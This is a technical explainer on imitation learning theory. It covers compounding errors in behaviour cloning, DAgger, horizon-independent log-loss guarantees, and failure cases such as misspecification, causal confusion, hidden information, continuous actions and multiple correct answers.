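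Errors can compound even when no single error is catastrophic. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. It sees the correct previous item in training but has to rely on its own previous prediction in use. If it errs 1% of the time in training, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, compared with one if it always saw the correct previous item.

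### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's states

Behaviour cloning does badly in these examples partly because nobody shows the learner what to do after a mistake. The original form of the lemma suggests a remedy, since it prices each mistake on the assumption that the demonstrator takes over. Let $\mu$ be the largest such price over all states and actions:

$$\mu=\max_{s,a,t}\big(V^*_t(s)-Q^*_t(s,a)\big)$$

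Foster and colleagues call this the *recoverability parameter*. If the learner disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of steps in the states *it* reaches, the lemma immediately gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le\mu H\varepsilon'$$

On the forgiving ledge $\mu$ is 1, and the loss grows linearly with $H$. If a slip drops the agent onto a lower path and the demonstrator would need five steps to climb back, $\mu$ is about 5 however long the walk is. On the fatal ledge, teaching can't help an agent that has already fallen, so $\mu$ is 100, the whole horizon, and the bound is quadratic again.

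The obstacle is that the original recordings cannot reveal $\varepsilon'$, because they cover the demonstrator's states only. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) collects the missing labels:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the trainer fits a first policy to its actions.
2. The trainer runs this policy and records the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
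3. The demonstrator labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The trainer adds the new labels to all the earlier data and fits the next policy to the whole collection.
5. The trainer repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

In step 2 the trainer can let the demonstrator choose some of the actions, so that a poor early policy does not waste time in states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that doing this only in the first round often works best.

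Every new policy reaches new states, so it is not obvious that the process converges. The proof treats each round as a turn in an online learning game, where the loss in round $i$ is policy $i$'s error rate on its own states. Under suitable conditions, retraining on all the accumulated data is a *no-regret* strategy, meaning that the average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $H$, some policy therefore has an error on its own states within order $1/H$ of the best achievable on the combined data. Multiplying this error by $\mu H$ gives a loss that grows linearly in $H$.

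This version of the guarantee assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not provide. It also compares the learner with the best policy available, so it is only useful if one policy can match the demonstrator on all the states collected. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. One earlier method, by Ross and Bagnell, avoided compounding errors by training a separate policy for each step in order, which is impractical when the horizon is long.

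People may also find it hard to supply the labels. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that constant switching between the policy's actions and the human's makes the system oscillate, which the human then struggles to correct. HG-DAgger, a variant, lets the human decide when to take over and hand back control. Other methods add a human correction to the policy's action without interrupting it, but the human has to adapt to the policy. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose without these difficulties.

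Swamy and colleagues analyse another case, where the learner can act in the environment but cannot query the demonstrator. A second network is trained to find a reward function that gives the learner's trajectories different scores from the demonstrator's, and the learner is trained to reduce that difference. If the remaining difference is $\varepsilon$ per step, the loss is at most of order $\varepsilon H$, even where the learner cannot recover from mistakes. But this $\varepsilon$ already includes the consequences of mistakes. After one early error in the CLIFF environment, the second network can penalise the learner for every later step at the bottom. Making $\varepsilon$ small is therefore harder than matching actions, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge.

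### Counting runs instead of steps

Behaviour cloning looks better if one asks how often the learner would copy a *whole run* without a mistake. For a deterministic demonstrator, let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner departs from it at least once during a trajectory. When the learner never departs, it collects the same rewards as the demonstrator. When it does, it loses at most $R$. So

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le R\rho$$

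This calculation can use either the learner's states or the demonstrator's, because both reach the same states until their first disagreement. Foster and colleagues consider this symmetry perhaps the most critical step of their proof, since it means they don't have to analyze how the learner behaves in unfamiliar states.

Summed log-loss is a direct measure of $\rho$ on the ledge. The probability of copying the whole run is the product of the probabilities of copying each action. If $\ell$ is the log-loss summed over the run, this product is $e^{-\ell}$, and the loss of return is at most $R(1-e^{-\ell})$. The two policies from the earlier example compare as follows:

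| | Errs at random on 1% of steps | Right first step 1% of the time, then perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 1% | 0.99% |
| Bound from the error rate, $\varepsilon H^2$ | 100 | 99 |
| Summed log-loss $\ell$, in nats | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Chance of copying the whole run, $e^{-\ell}$ | 36.6% | 1% |
| Bound from log-loss, $R(1-e^{-\ell})$ | 63.4 | 99 |
| Actual loss if a slip is fatal | 37.2 | 99 |
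| Actual loss if a slip costs one step | 1 | 0.99 |

A nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms. The log-loss bound is exact for the policy that usually fails immediately. It is loose for the policy that errs at random, which often collects much of its reward before its first error, and very loose for both policies on the forgiving ledge. If chance affects which states the demonstrator meets, $\ell$ varies from run to run, but the bound still holds with $\ell$ replaced by its average, because $e^{-\ell}$ is convex.

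$H$ does not appear explicitly in this bound, but $\ell$ can grow with $H$. A policy with a fixed 1% error rate per step has a summed log-loss of about $0.01H$, so it will almost certainly slip if the ledge is long enough. To keep $\ell$ constant as $H$ grows, the per-step error rate has to fall in proportion to $1/H$. Whether behaviour cloning can achieve this depends on how much the trainer learns from each recorded run.

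### What a set of recordings guarantees

Foster and colleagues begin with the older argument, in which a learner has $n$ recorded runs and chooses among $N$ policies, including the demonstrator's. Standard classification theory gives a per-step error rate of order $(\log N)/n$. Multiplying this rate by $RH$, as in the quadratic bound, gives a loss of order $RH(\log N)/n$.

Each half of this argument is tight, but no policy can make both tight at once. The error rate per step is highest when a learner that goes wrong on a run does so at every step, while the factor $RH$ is necessary when it goes wrong at just one step. Observing $n$ runs without a disagreement is evidence that $\rho$ is at most of order $(\log N)/n$, and multiplying this bound by $R$ introduces no factor of $H$.

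To extend this reasoning to log-loss, Foster and colleagues use the fact that the policy with the lowest log-loss makes the recorded trajectories most likely. The learner needs no model of the environment for this, because the environment's contribution to the probability of a trajectory does not depend on the policy:

$$\mathbb{P}^\pi(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

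Minimising log-loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution of whole trajectories. The appropriate measure of success is the squared *Hellinger distance* between the learner's distribution and the demonstrator's:

$$D^2(\mathbb{P}^\pi,\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*})=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^\pi(\tau)}-\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common, though some definitions halve it. In the ledge example it equals $2-2e^{-\ell/2}$, which is 0.79 for the policy that errs at random and 1.8 for the one that usually fails immediately. Unlike log-loss, it stays finite when a policy gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator takes.

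Maximum likelihood makes this distance small for a fairly simple reason, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation in environments whose dynamics change, sets out the main step. Take the probability that a candidate policy gives to all $n$ runs and divide it by the probability that the demonstrator's own policy gives them. The square root of this ratio averages at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$ over possible sets of recordings. A candidate can beat the demonstrator's policy on log-loss only if the ratio is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the chance of this is also at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Adding up these chances over the $N$ candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the winner satisfies

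$$D^2\le\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

Foster and colleagues prove that for a deterministic demonstrator the lost return is at most $4RD^2$, and hence that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le\frac{8R\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies and $\delta=0.01$, about 3,060 runs are enough to guarantee a loss of at most 5% of $R$, whether each run has ten steps or ten thousand. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies. For infinite classes, Foster and colleagues replace $N$ with a count of policies that differ noticeably from one another. For some standard classes, this adds a factor that grows only with the logarithm of $H$.

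The size of the policy class may itself depend on the horizon. If one set of parameters governs every step, as in a language model, $\log N$ need not grow with $H$. If each step has a separate policy, chosen from $N_1$ options, then $\log N$ is $H\log N_1$. Foster and colleagues compare the cases as follows, leaving out constants and, in the last row, logarithmic factors:

| Demonstrator and policy class | Total reward at most $R$, a constant | Up to 1 per step, so $R=H$ |
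|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, parameters shared across steps | $R\log N/n$ | $H\log N/n$ |
| Deterministic, separate policy for each step | $HR\log N_1/n$ | $H^2\log N_1/n$ |
| Stochastic, parameters shared, worst case | $R\sqrt{\log N/n}$ | $H\sqrt{\log N/n}$ |

DAgger's corresponding guarantee, for a deterministic demonstrator, is $\mu H\log N/n$ when steps share parameters. When each step can earn a reward of up to 1, this is no better than behaviour cloning unless $\mu$ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues show that no algorithm can do better in general. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, with $\mu$ equal to 1, and every learner loses at least a constant times $H/n$ in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator. DAgger does help when each step has its own policy, because it reduces the $H^2$ in the table to about $\mu H$, but Foster and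 colleagues note that virtually all practical work shares parameters.

These results are consistent with the quadratic bound, which still applies when only a policy's error rate is known. Accuracy is as good a training objective as log-loss in the special case where every candidate policy is deterministic and one of them matches the recordings perfectly, because choosing that policy gives the same guarantee. The two objectives differ when training stops short of the optimum. An excess error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step can lower the outcome by $RH\varepsilon$, while an excess log-loss of $\varepsilon$ lowers it by only about $R\varepsilon$. Part of this difference is due to units, because the log-loss here is summed over the run, while practitioners usually report an average per token. An average excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is too large for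 the guarantee to be informative.

The assumption that one candidate is exactly the demonstrator's policy also matters a great deal, because without it the loss can again depend on the horizon. Even with that assumption, querying the demonstrator can help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the demonstrator's first action is extremely complicated to predict, but the second can make up for any error in the first. Behaviour cloning has to learn the first action, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction.

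### Demonstrators that act at random

People do not write the same sentence every time, so a demonstrator of text is usually stochastic. The probability of disagreement $\rho$ is then no use, because even a perfect copy of the demonstrator would often choose a different action from it. Foster and colleagues obtain a bound from Hellinger distance instead, whose leading term is

$$\sqrt{6\,\sigma^2 D^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\Big[\big(V^*_t(s_t)-Q^*_t(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

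Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices affect its return. It is zero for a deterministic demonstrator, which leaves only a smaller term proportional to $RD^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. For any number of steps, $\sigma^2$ is at most $R^2$.

Since $D^2$ shrinks like $1/n$, the loss now shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it takes four times as many recordings. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a fair coin to choose between a route with return 1 and a route with return 0. In 100 runs, the share that take the better route will typically differ from one half by about five percentage points, so the expected return of a learner that reproduces the observed share will differ from the demonstrator's by about 0.05. The difference can go in either direction, but the learner can't tell from the recordings which route is better.

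With rewards at every step and a stochastic demonstrator, the worst-case loss is $H\sqrt{\log N/n}$, so the number of runs $n$ must grow with $H^2$ to keep the loss fixed. Foster and colleagues prove that querying the demonstrator does not remove this quadratic growth in general. Growth in proportion to $H$ is enough if no single action can raise or lower the demonstrator's later return by more than a constant.

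For a language model with one pass-or-fail score per answer, $R$ is 1 and the bound does not explicitly depend on the answer's length. Some researchers have argued that errors must accumulate as a model predicts one token after another. Foster and colleagues think the accumulation seen in practice more likely occurs because the architecture, the data or the optimisation makes it hard to get $D^2$ small than because next-token prediction has a fundamental limit. Their argument does not establish how small $D^2$ is for any real model.

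### Experiments with longer horizons

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training imitators on runs of 50 to 500 steps. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure tries to walk to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. The demonstrators were networks trained by RL that always took their average or most probable action, which made them deterministic. Each imitator started from random weights but had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. They rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total reward was the same at every horizon.

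For a given number of recorded runs, the imitator's loss in Walker2d was largely independent of the horizon. In BeamRider it fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples. Both tasks require much the same behaviour throughout, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the horizon but also favours the imitator.

Loss rose with the horizon in the other two tasks. In one, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order. In the other, a car had to avoid obstacles, and the rise was slight. Foster and colleagues attribute the increases to policies that become more complex as the task gets longer. As evidence, they report that a measure based on the size of the demonstrator network's weights grew with the horizon, strongly for the brackets and mildly for the car. This is consistent with the theory, but it means that "no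 explicit dependence on $H$" can still allow considerable dependence in practice.

The experiments also don't show that log-loss was essential. Squared error performed about as well in Walker2d and the car task, though training with it failed in BeamRider. Log-loss was a more useful measure of progress than squared error. During one Walker2d training run, log-loss on unseen recordings tracked reward closely, while policies with nearly the same squared error earned quite different rewards.

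The guarantee also does not strictly apply to Walker2d. Its actions are lists of six real numbers, and a learner that samples from a smooth distribution has zero probability of reproducing one exactly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that both the log-loss guarantee and the older accuracy bounds become vacuous for deterministic demonstrators with continuous actions, and avoids this in its own analysis by adding noise to the demonstrator. The good results in Walker2d must therefore depend partly on something the theory leaves out, such as nearly correct movements usually being good enough.

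### Noisy demonstrators

Methods resembling DAgger often beat behaviour cloning in practice, which is puzzling if behaviour cloning is optimal. For language models, the method closest to DAgger is *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that this often outperforms SFT on the teacher's responses even when the two models have the same architecture, so the student should be able to represent the teacher's policy.

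Their explanation is that the demonstrator makes mistakes that the learner should not copy. In their model, each action comes from a clean policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ and from noise otherwise. The learner observes only the noisy behaviour, but the goal is to match the clean policy's return. They prove that once $\eta$ is larger than about $1/H$, learning from recordings alone can require a number of runs that grows exponentially with $H$, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise is like.

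Recordings of a noisy demonstrator rarely show the later part of a clean run. On a 100-step ledge with 5% noise, only 0.6% of runs contain no noisy action, so if mistakes are fatal, the learner hardly ever sees what the demonstrator does near the far end. When the learner acts for itself and asks the noisy demonstrator about each state, noise corrupts some of the answers but does not push the learner off the path. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed then grows no faster than $H^2$. If the clean policy is deterministic and the noise is not too strong or too concentrated on one action, the number of rounds need not grow with $H$ at all, even when the learner does not know the noise.

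The analysis also suggests changing on-policy distillation so that the student generates responses as it will in actual use, for instance by always taking its most probable token, while still learning from the teacher's full probability distribution. Sriraman and colleagues tried this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted 20% of the time, and on school mathematics problems, with a teacher sampling at a temperature of 4, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. Their method clearly beat SFT and standard on-policy distillation in both cases. With clean teachers it was only competitive with them, as the earlier theory predicts.

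## When low log-loss does not secure a good outcome

The horizon-independent guarantee for log-loss holds only under certain conditions. One of the candidate policies must be exactly the demonstrator's, and the learner must see everything that the demonstrator acts on. The learner must also be able to reproduce an action exactly and have enough recordings for the number of candidate policies. Even then, the guarantee ensures only a return close to the demonstrator's. Real training often breaks one or more of these conditions, and the consequences depend on which ones fail.

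### No candidate matches the demonstrator

A language model may be too small to represent all the text on the internet, or it may be a small student copying a large teacher. Theorists call this *misspecification*. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how much worse the learner's choice can then be than the best available policy. They look for guarantees of the form

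$$D^2(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*})\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\mathbb{P}^{\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*})+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2(n)$$

where $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between distributions of whole runs, $\hat\pi$ is the learner's choice, $\Pi$ is the set of candidates, and the last term vanishes as the number of recordings $n$ grows. The constant $C$ is the *approximation factor*. If $C$ is 1, a learner with unlimited data does as well as the best candidate. For log-loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even if the best candidate is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the demonstrator, log-loss can select one whose distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, up to a constant ceiling.

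Suppose a demonstrator has one fixed answer to each prompt, $H$ tokens long, and one prompt in a thousand is in French. Model A writes perfect English but gives each correct French token a probability of 1%. Model B gives each correct token a probability of 99.6% in both languages.

| $H$ | Summed log-loss, A | Summed log-loss, B | Answers A copies exactly | Answers B copies exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
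| 10 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 99.9% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 99.9% | 1.8% |

B has the lower average log-loss at every length, so a learner with plenty of data picks B, which is a very bad choice at 1,000 tokens. A fails on very few prompts, but each failure adds 4.6 to its log-loss for every token in the answer. A completely wrong answer counts only once in Hellinger distance, whatever its length. If A gave French tokens a probability of zero, a single French example would make its log-loss infinite.

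More recordings do not help here, because they only confirm that B has the lower log-loss. A larger model that combined A's English with B's French would solve the problem.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a learner can avoid this growth in principle, using the recordings alone. Their method, the *ρ-estimator*, compares candidates two at a time. For each recorded run it takes $x$, the probability that one candidate gives to the whole run divided by the probability that the other gives, and computes

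$$\tau(x)=\frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1}$$

This always lies between −1 and 1, so a few bad runs cannot outweigh many good ones. In the example with 1,000 tokens, each English answer counts 0.76 in favour of A and each French answer counts 1 against it, so A wins easily. The learner chooses the candidate whose strongest rival has the smallest advantage over it, and $C$ is then a constant. But finding the strongest rival among all the settings of a neural network is itself a hard search, so the method is impractical.

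Practical methods add up a separate loss for each token. Rohatgi and colleagues find that, in the worst case, every objective of this type has a $C$ at least proportional to $H$. Making log-loss more robust, for example by mixing some of the demonstrator's probability into the learner's before taking the logarithm, removes the infinite losses and brings $C$ down to about $H$, apart from logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds even when the learner has access to the demonstrator's exact probabilities, so it does not come from a shortage of data.

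That result is less alarming than it sounds. The proof uses policies that share no parameters across steps, and its best candidate has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the demonstrator. Even multiplied by $H$, this error is negligible on a long sequence. The failure of ordinary log-loss is more worrying because it can occur when the best candidate is wrong by a noticeable amount.

Their last result concerns computation. For a simple class of models that choose each token by a softmax over fixed features, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor that grows like $e^{(\ln H)^c}$ with $c$ below 1, which is slower than any positive power of $H$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can reach $H/K$ for any constant $K$, though it needs more computation as $K$ rises. Neither bound settles whether an efficient algorithm can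 reach a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$.

### An input that gives the answer away

Low error can also come from relying on the wrong input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light, but when it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes. An identical network trained on images without the dashboard has to predict braking from pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

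A policy that repeats the previous action can be highly accurate without having learned when to brake. If a driver brakes for one stretch of 50 frames in 1,000, the policy is wrong on only two frames, when braking starts and when it stops, so its accuracy is 99.8%.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately created the problem in several standard control tasks by adding the previous action to the learner's input. In the Atari game Pong, for example, they showed that action as a symbol on the screen. Policies given the symbol had a lower loss on unseen demonstrations but earned less reward when they played. Across the tasks, policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or never matched them.

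The same pattern appears in experiments where nobody deliberately added a misleading input. De Haan and colleagues cite driving experiments by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared networks with and without a record of the car's past positions. The network with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When driving, however, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions and interventions as the network without the record.

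This does not contradict the guarantee. The policy that repeats the previous action departs from the demonstrator in every run that includes braking, so its log-loss summed over a run is not close to zero. With enough recordings, a flexible learner should learn that pedestrians predict the action in the few frames where the light does not, but in practice those frames are a tiny part of the training signal.

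*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a network that can reproduce one term of its target exactly by copying its input. This shortcut is the exact solution of the imitation problem, so no amount of data removes it.

If the trainer knows which input is misleading, the remedy can be fairly simple. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method for when that input is the previous action, and the method needs only the recorded demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues address the case where the trainer does not know which input is misleading. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off, which gives $2^n$ candidate policies for $n$ inputs. They then either ask the demonstrator about the states on which the candidates disagree most, or run the candidates and compare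 their returns. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer queries than DAgger, because the answers only have to distinguish between a limited set of candidates.

It is unclear how general these remedies are. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that each known instance has so far needed its own fix or expensive queries to the demonstrator, and that no fix has been shown to work on another instance. It also notes that some earlier work rejects the causal explanation and attributes the problem to the unfamiliar states that the learner's own actions produce. The distinction may matter little to a trainer, since querying the demonstrator in those states helps under either explanation.

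### The demonstrator knows something the learner does not

Unlike the driving network, which had too much information, the learners in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) have too little. In the paper's smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The learner sees only which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside.

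Each box is right half the time, so with the information it has, the learner minimizes its log-loss by giving each a probability of one half. That log-loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. But the learner wins the prize only half the time, while the demonstrator always wins it.

A further problem arises if the learner also predicts what happens next. In every recording, the opened box contains the prize, so a model fitted to these recordings will predict a prize after *any* choice, including its own random one. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. Unlike the demonstrator's choice, the learner's does not depend on the prize's location, so it is not evidence of where the prize is.

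Hidden information breaks the step in the argument for log-loss where the environment's contribution to a trajectory's probability cancels out. That step requires the contribution to be the same whoever acts, and here it differs. An opened box contains the prize every time when the demonstrator opens it, but only half the time when the learner does.

Over many steps, self-delusion can stop an agent from learning by trial and error. Ortega and colleagues consider a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator tries a machine and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that this machine is the best to a third of what they were, lowering its probability from 20% to about 8%. But an imitator that treats its own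 choice as if the demonstrator had made it also multiplies the odds by six, because the demonstrator picks the best machine six times as often as any other. The probability then rises to 33%, and the imitator becomes more likely to choose the machine again after losing on it.

In two of three sample runs of 20 steps, the imitator that made this error settled on a wrong machine. In three runs where the imitator treated only the payouts as evidence, not its own choices, it ended up choosing mostly the best machine every time.

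A language model can make the same error whenever it reads its own text. People generally write with knowledge that is not on the page, so a statement in the training data is usually some evidence that it is true. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. Even after a customer corrects it twice, it returns to cheeseburgers, partly because its own earlier statements are in the conversation.

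The remedy is to have an informed demonstrator label the learner's own runs, as in DAgger. Training on those answers teaches the learner to discount its own choices. In its original setting, DAgger is unnecessary if the learner can predict the demonstrator perfectly. The bias from hidden information, however, remains no matter how large the model is or how many recordings it has. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone in this setting an open problem. They also noted that the bias is often small in practice, because what the learner observes may reveal most of the hidden information.

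### Actions that are real numbers

The log-loss guarantee does not apply when actions are real numbers, as in Walker2d, because a learner almost never matches them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with an unknown function whose slope is never steeper than 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can reduce its error to about $1/n$, but in the worst case it almost never outputs exactly the right value, so its 0-1 loss is 1 however much data it has. The outcome then depends on whether small errors grow over successive actions.

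One might expect them to do so in a *stable* system, where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues assume this kind of stability both when the system runs by itself and when the demonstrator controls it. Even so, they construct tasks in which the imitator's loss is at least proportional to

$$1.05^H\,\varepsilon_n$$

until it reaches a ceiling, where $\varepsilon_n$ is the error a good learner can achieve on the demonstrator's own states. The multiplier is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. If $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/n$, every 14 extra steps double the number of recordings required.

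The result covers every method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy, or one that adds the same random noise in every state. It even covers methods that have access to the rewards.

The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the recordings. The state has two coordinates, and in the relevant recordings the first is always zero. Each system is stable if left alone, one of them because the second coordinate pulls the first back. The demonstrator's actions cancel that pull, so an imitator that copies them must supply its own correction for deviations in the first coordinate, and no recording shows what that correction should be. For one setting of the construction, a correction of strength $a$ multiplies a deviation at each step by $|1.5+a|$ in one system and by $|a-0.875|$ in the other. No value of $a$ makes both factors less than 1. The best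 compromise makes both about 1.19, so a deviation grows about thirtyfold in 20 steps.

As Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a task of this kind, validation loss fell but the deviation in actual runs rose. Random actions eventually did better than every policy they trained, because the system recovers from random disturbances on its own.

Robots nevertheless learn quite well from demonstrations, perhaps partly because of *action chunking*, in which a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. This gives the system time to settle instead of letting the policy amplify a deviation at every step. In the experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunking avoided the exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that long enough chunks prevent it whenever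 the system is stable without feedback. Many robot arms meet this condition because a low-level controller moves the arm to the position the policy specifies.

Without that stability, the multiplier can be as large as $2^H$ whatever the algorithm, so the trainer has to change the data. One way is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions while recording, so that the recordings show how the demonstrator responds to small deviations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* proves that this also avoids exponential growth, provided that the demonstrator can recover from disturbances. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that query the demonstrator repeatedly.

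### Many correct answers, one recorded

A mathematics problem may have millions of acceptable written solutions, while the training data contain only one. A learner that minimises log-loss has to model how the demonstrator chooses among these solutions, down to wording and punctuation, even though a verifier would accept any of them. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that assuming a simple rule for which answers are correct is more reasonable than assuming one for how particular people write them.

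Minimizing log-loss can provably select a policy that is usually wrong. Suppose a question has two possible marking schemes, one accepting 101 answers and the other 100, with only one answer in common. For each scheme, the learner has a policy that picks uniformly at random from the accepted answers. If the demonstrator always gives the shared answer, the policy for the smaller scheme has the lower log-loss, because it gives that answer a probability of 1/100 rather than 1/101. But if the larger scheme is the right one, this policy is correct only 1% of the time. More demonstrations would not change which policy is selected, because they would all show the same answer.

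Joshi and colleagues propose learning the marking scheme instead. Their learner begins with equal weight on every candidate scheme and repeats these steps:

1. It receives a question and gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it.
2. It sees one correct answer from the demonstrator, but nobody tells it whether its own answer was correct.
3. It discards every scheme that rejects the demonstrator's answer.
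4. It doubles the weight of every remaining scheme that rejects its own answer.

The last step works even if the learner's answer was right, because the total weight never increases. The schemes that gain weight accept the demonstrator's answer and reject the learner's. Together they weigh no more than the schemes that do the opposite, which the learner discards. If they weighed more, the learner would have chosen the demonstrator's answer. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the true scheme, which cannot exceed the original total. With $|\mathcal{R}|$ schemes, the learner therefore makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, or 19 for a million schemes. But it has to keep a weight for every scheme, which is impossible if each setting of a neural network counts as a scheme.

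Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, look for a remedy that fits ordinary fine-tuning. They start with an example in which log-loss fails even though the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. Every question has three possible answers; 1 and 2 are correct, and 3 is wrong. The demonstrator picks 1 or 2 with equal probability. Each alternative policy favours one of the correct answers to each question, giving it probability 5/8, the other correct answer 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4. There is an alternative policy for every possible combination of favoured answers across the questions.

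If no question appears twice in the data, one of the alternatives has favourites that match every recorded answer. It beats the demonstrator's policy on log-loss and is wrong a quarter of the time:

| Policy | Log-loss on the recordings | Entropy | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Matching alternative | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1/4 |

The learner fails here because it has too few recordings relative to the number of candidates. The number of alternatives doubles with each possible question, and Dhanakshirur and colleagues use a larger set of questions for larger samples, so the chance of a sample without repeats stays above one in eight as the sample grows. If each question appeared many times, the demonstrator would contradict the favourite half the time. The alternative's log-loss would then rise to about 1.27, and the learner would choose correctly.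 Collecting new answers to old questions therefore helps, but adding new questions may not. The example also lets each question have its own favourite, unrelated to the others, which is more freedom than a real network is likely to use.

The bad policy in the table also has higher *entropy*, meaning that it spreads its probability more widely, so a possible remedy is to penalize entropy. Dhanakshirur and colleagues do this by adding $\lambda$ times the entropy to the log-loss. In this example, the demonstrator's policy has the lower total for any $\lambda$ above about 1.08. Chen and colleagues did the reverse when they added a bonus for higher entropy to expected reward.

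For language models, they apply the penalty to each token's distribution. They fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP) and competition mathematics (MATH), then measured how often a single answer passed the verifier. "Greedy" means always taking the most probable token, and the sampled results use a temperature of 0.8:

| Task and model size | Greedy, log-loss alone | Greedy, best penalty | Sampled, log-loss alone | Sampled, best penalty |
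|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.1% | 58.2% | 38.3% | 57.3% |
| MBPP, 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| MATH, 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% | 37.0% | 46.8% |

The greedy gains are more convincing than the sampled gains. A lower-entropy model behaves much like one sampled at a lower temperature, so the larger sampled gains may partly reflect an effect that lowering the temperature would also produce. The greedy gains are probably somewhat inflated too, because they use whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the same 200 to 500 test problems. The comparison is also with ordinary fine-tuning rather than the original models, so it does not show that fine-tuning on these solutions was worthwhile.

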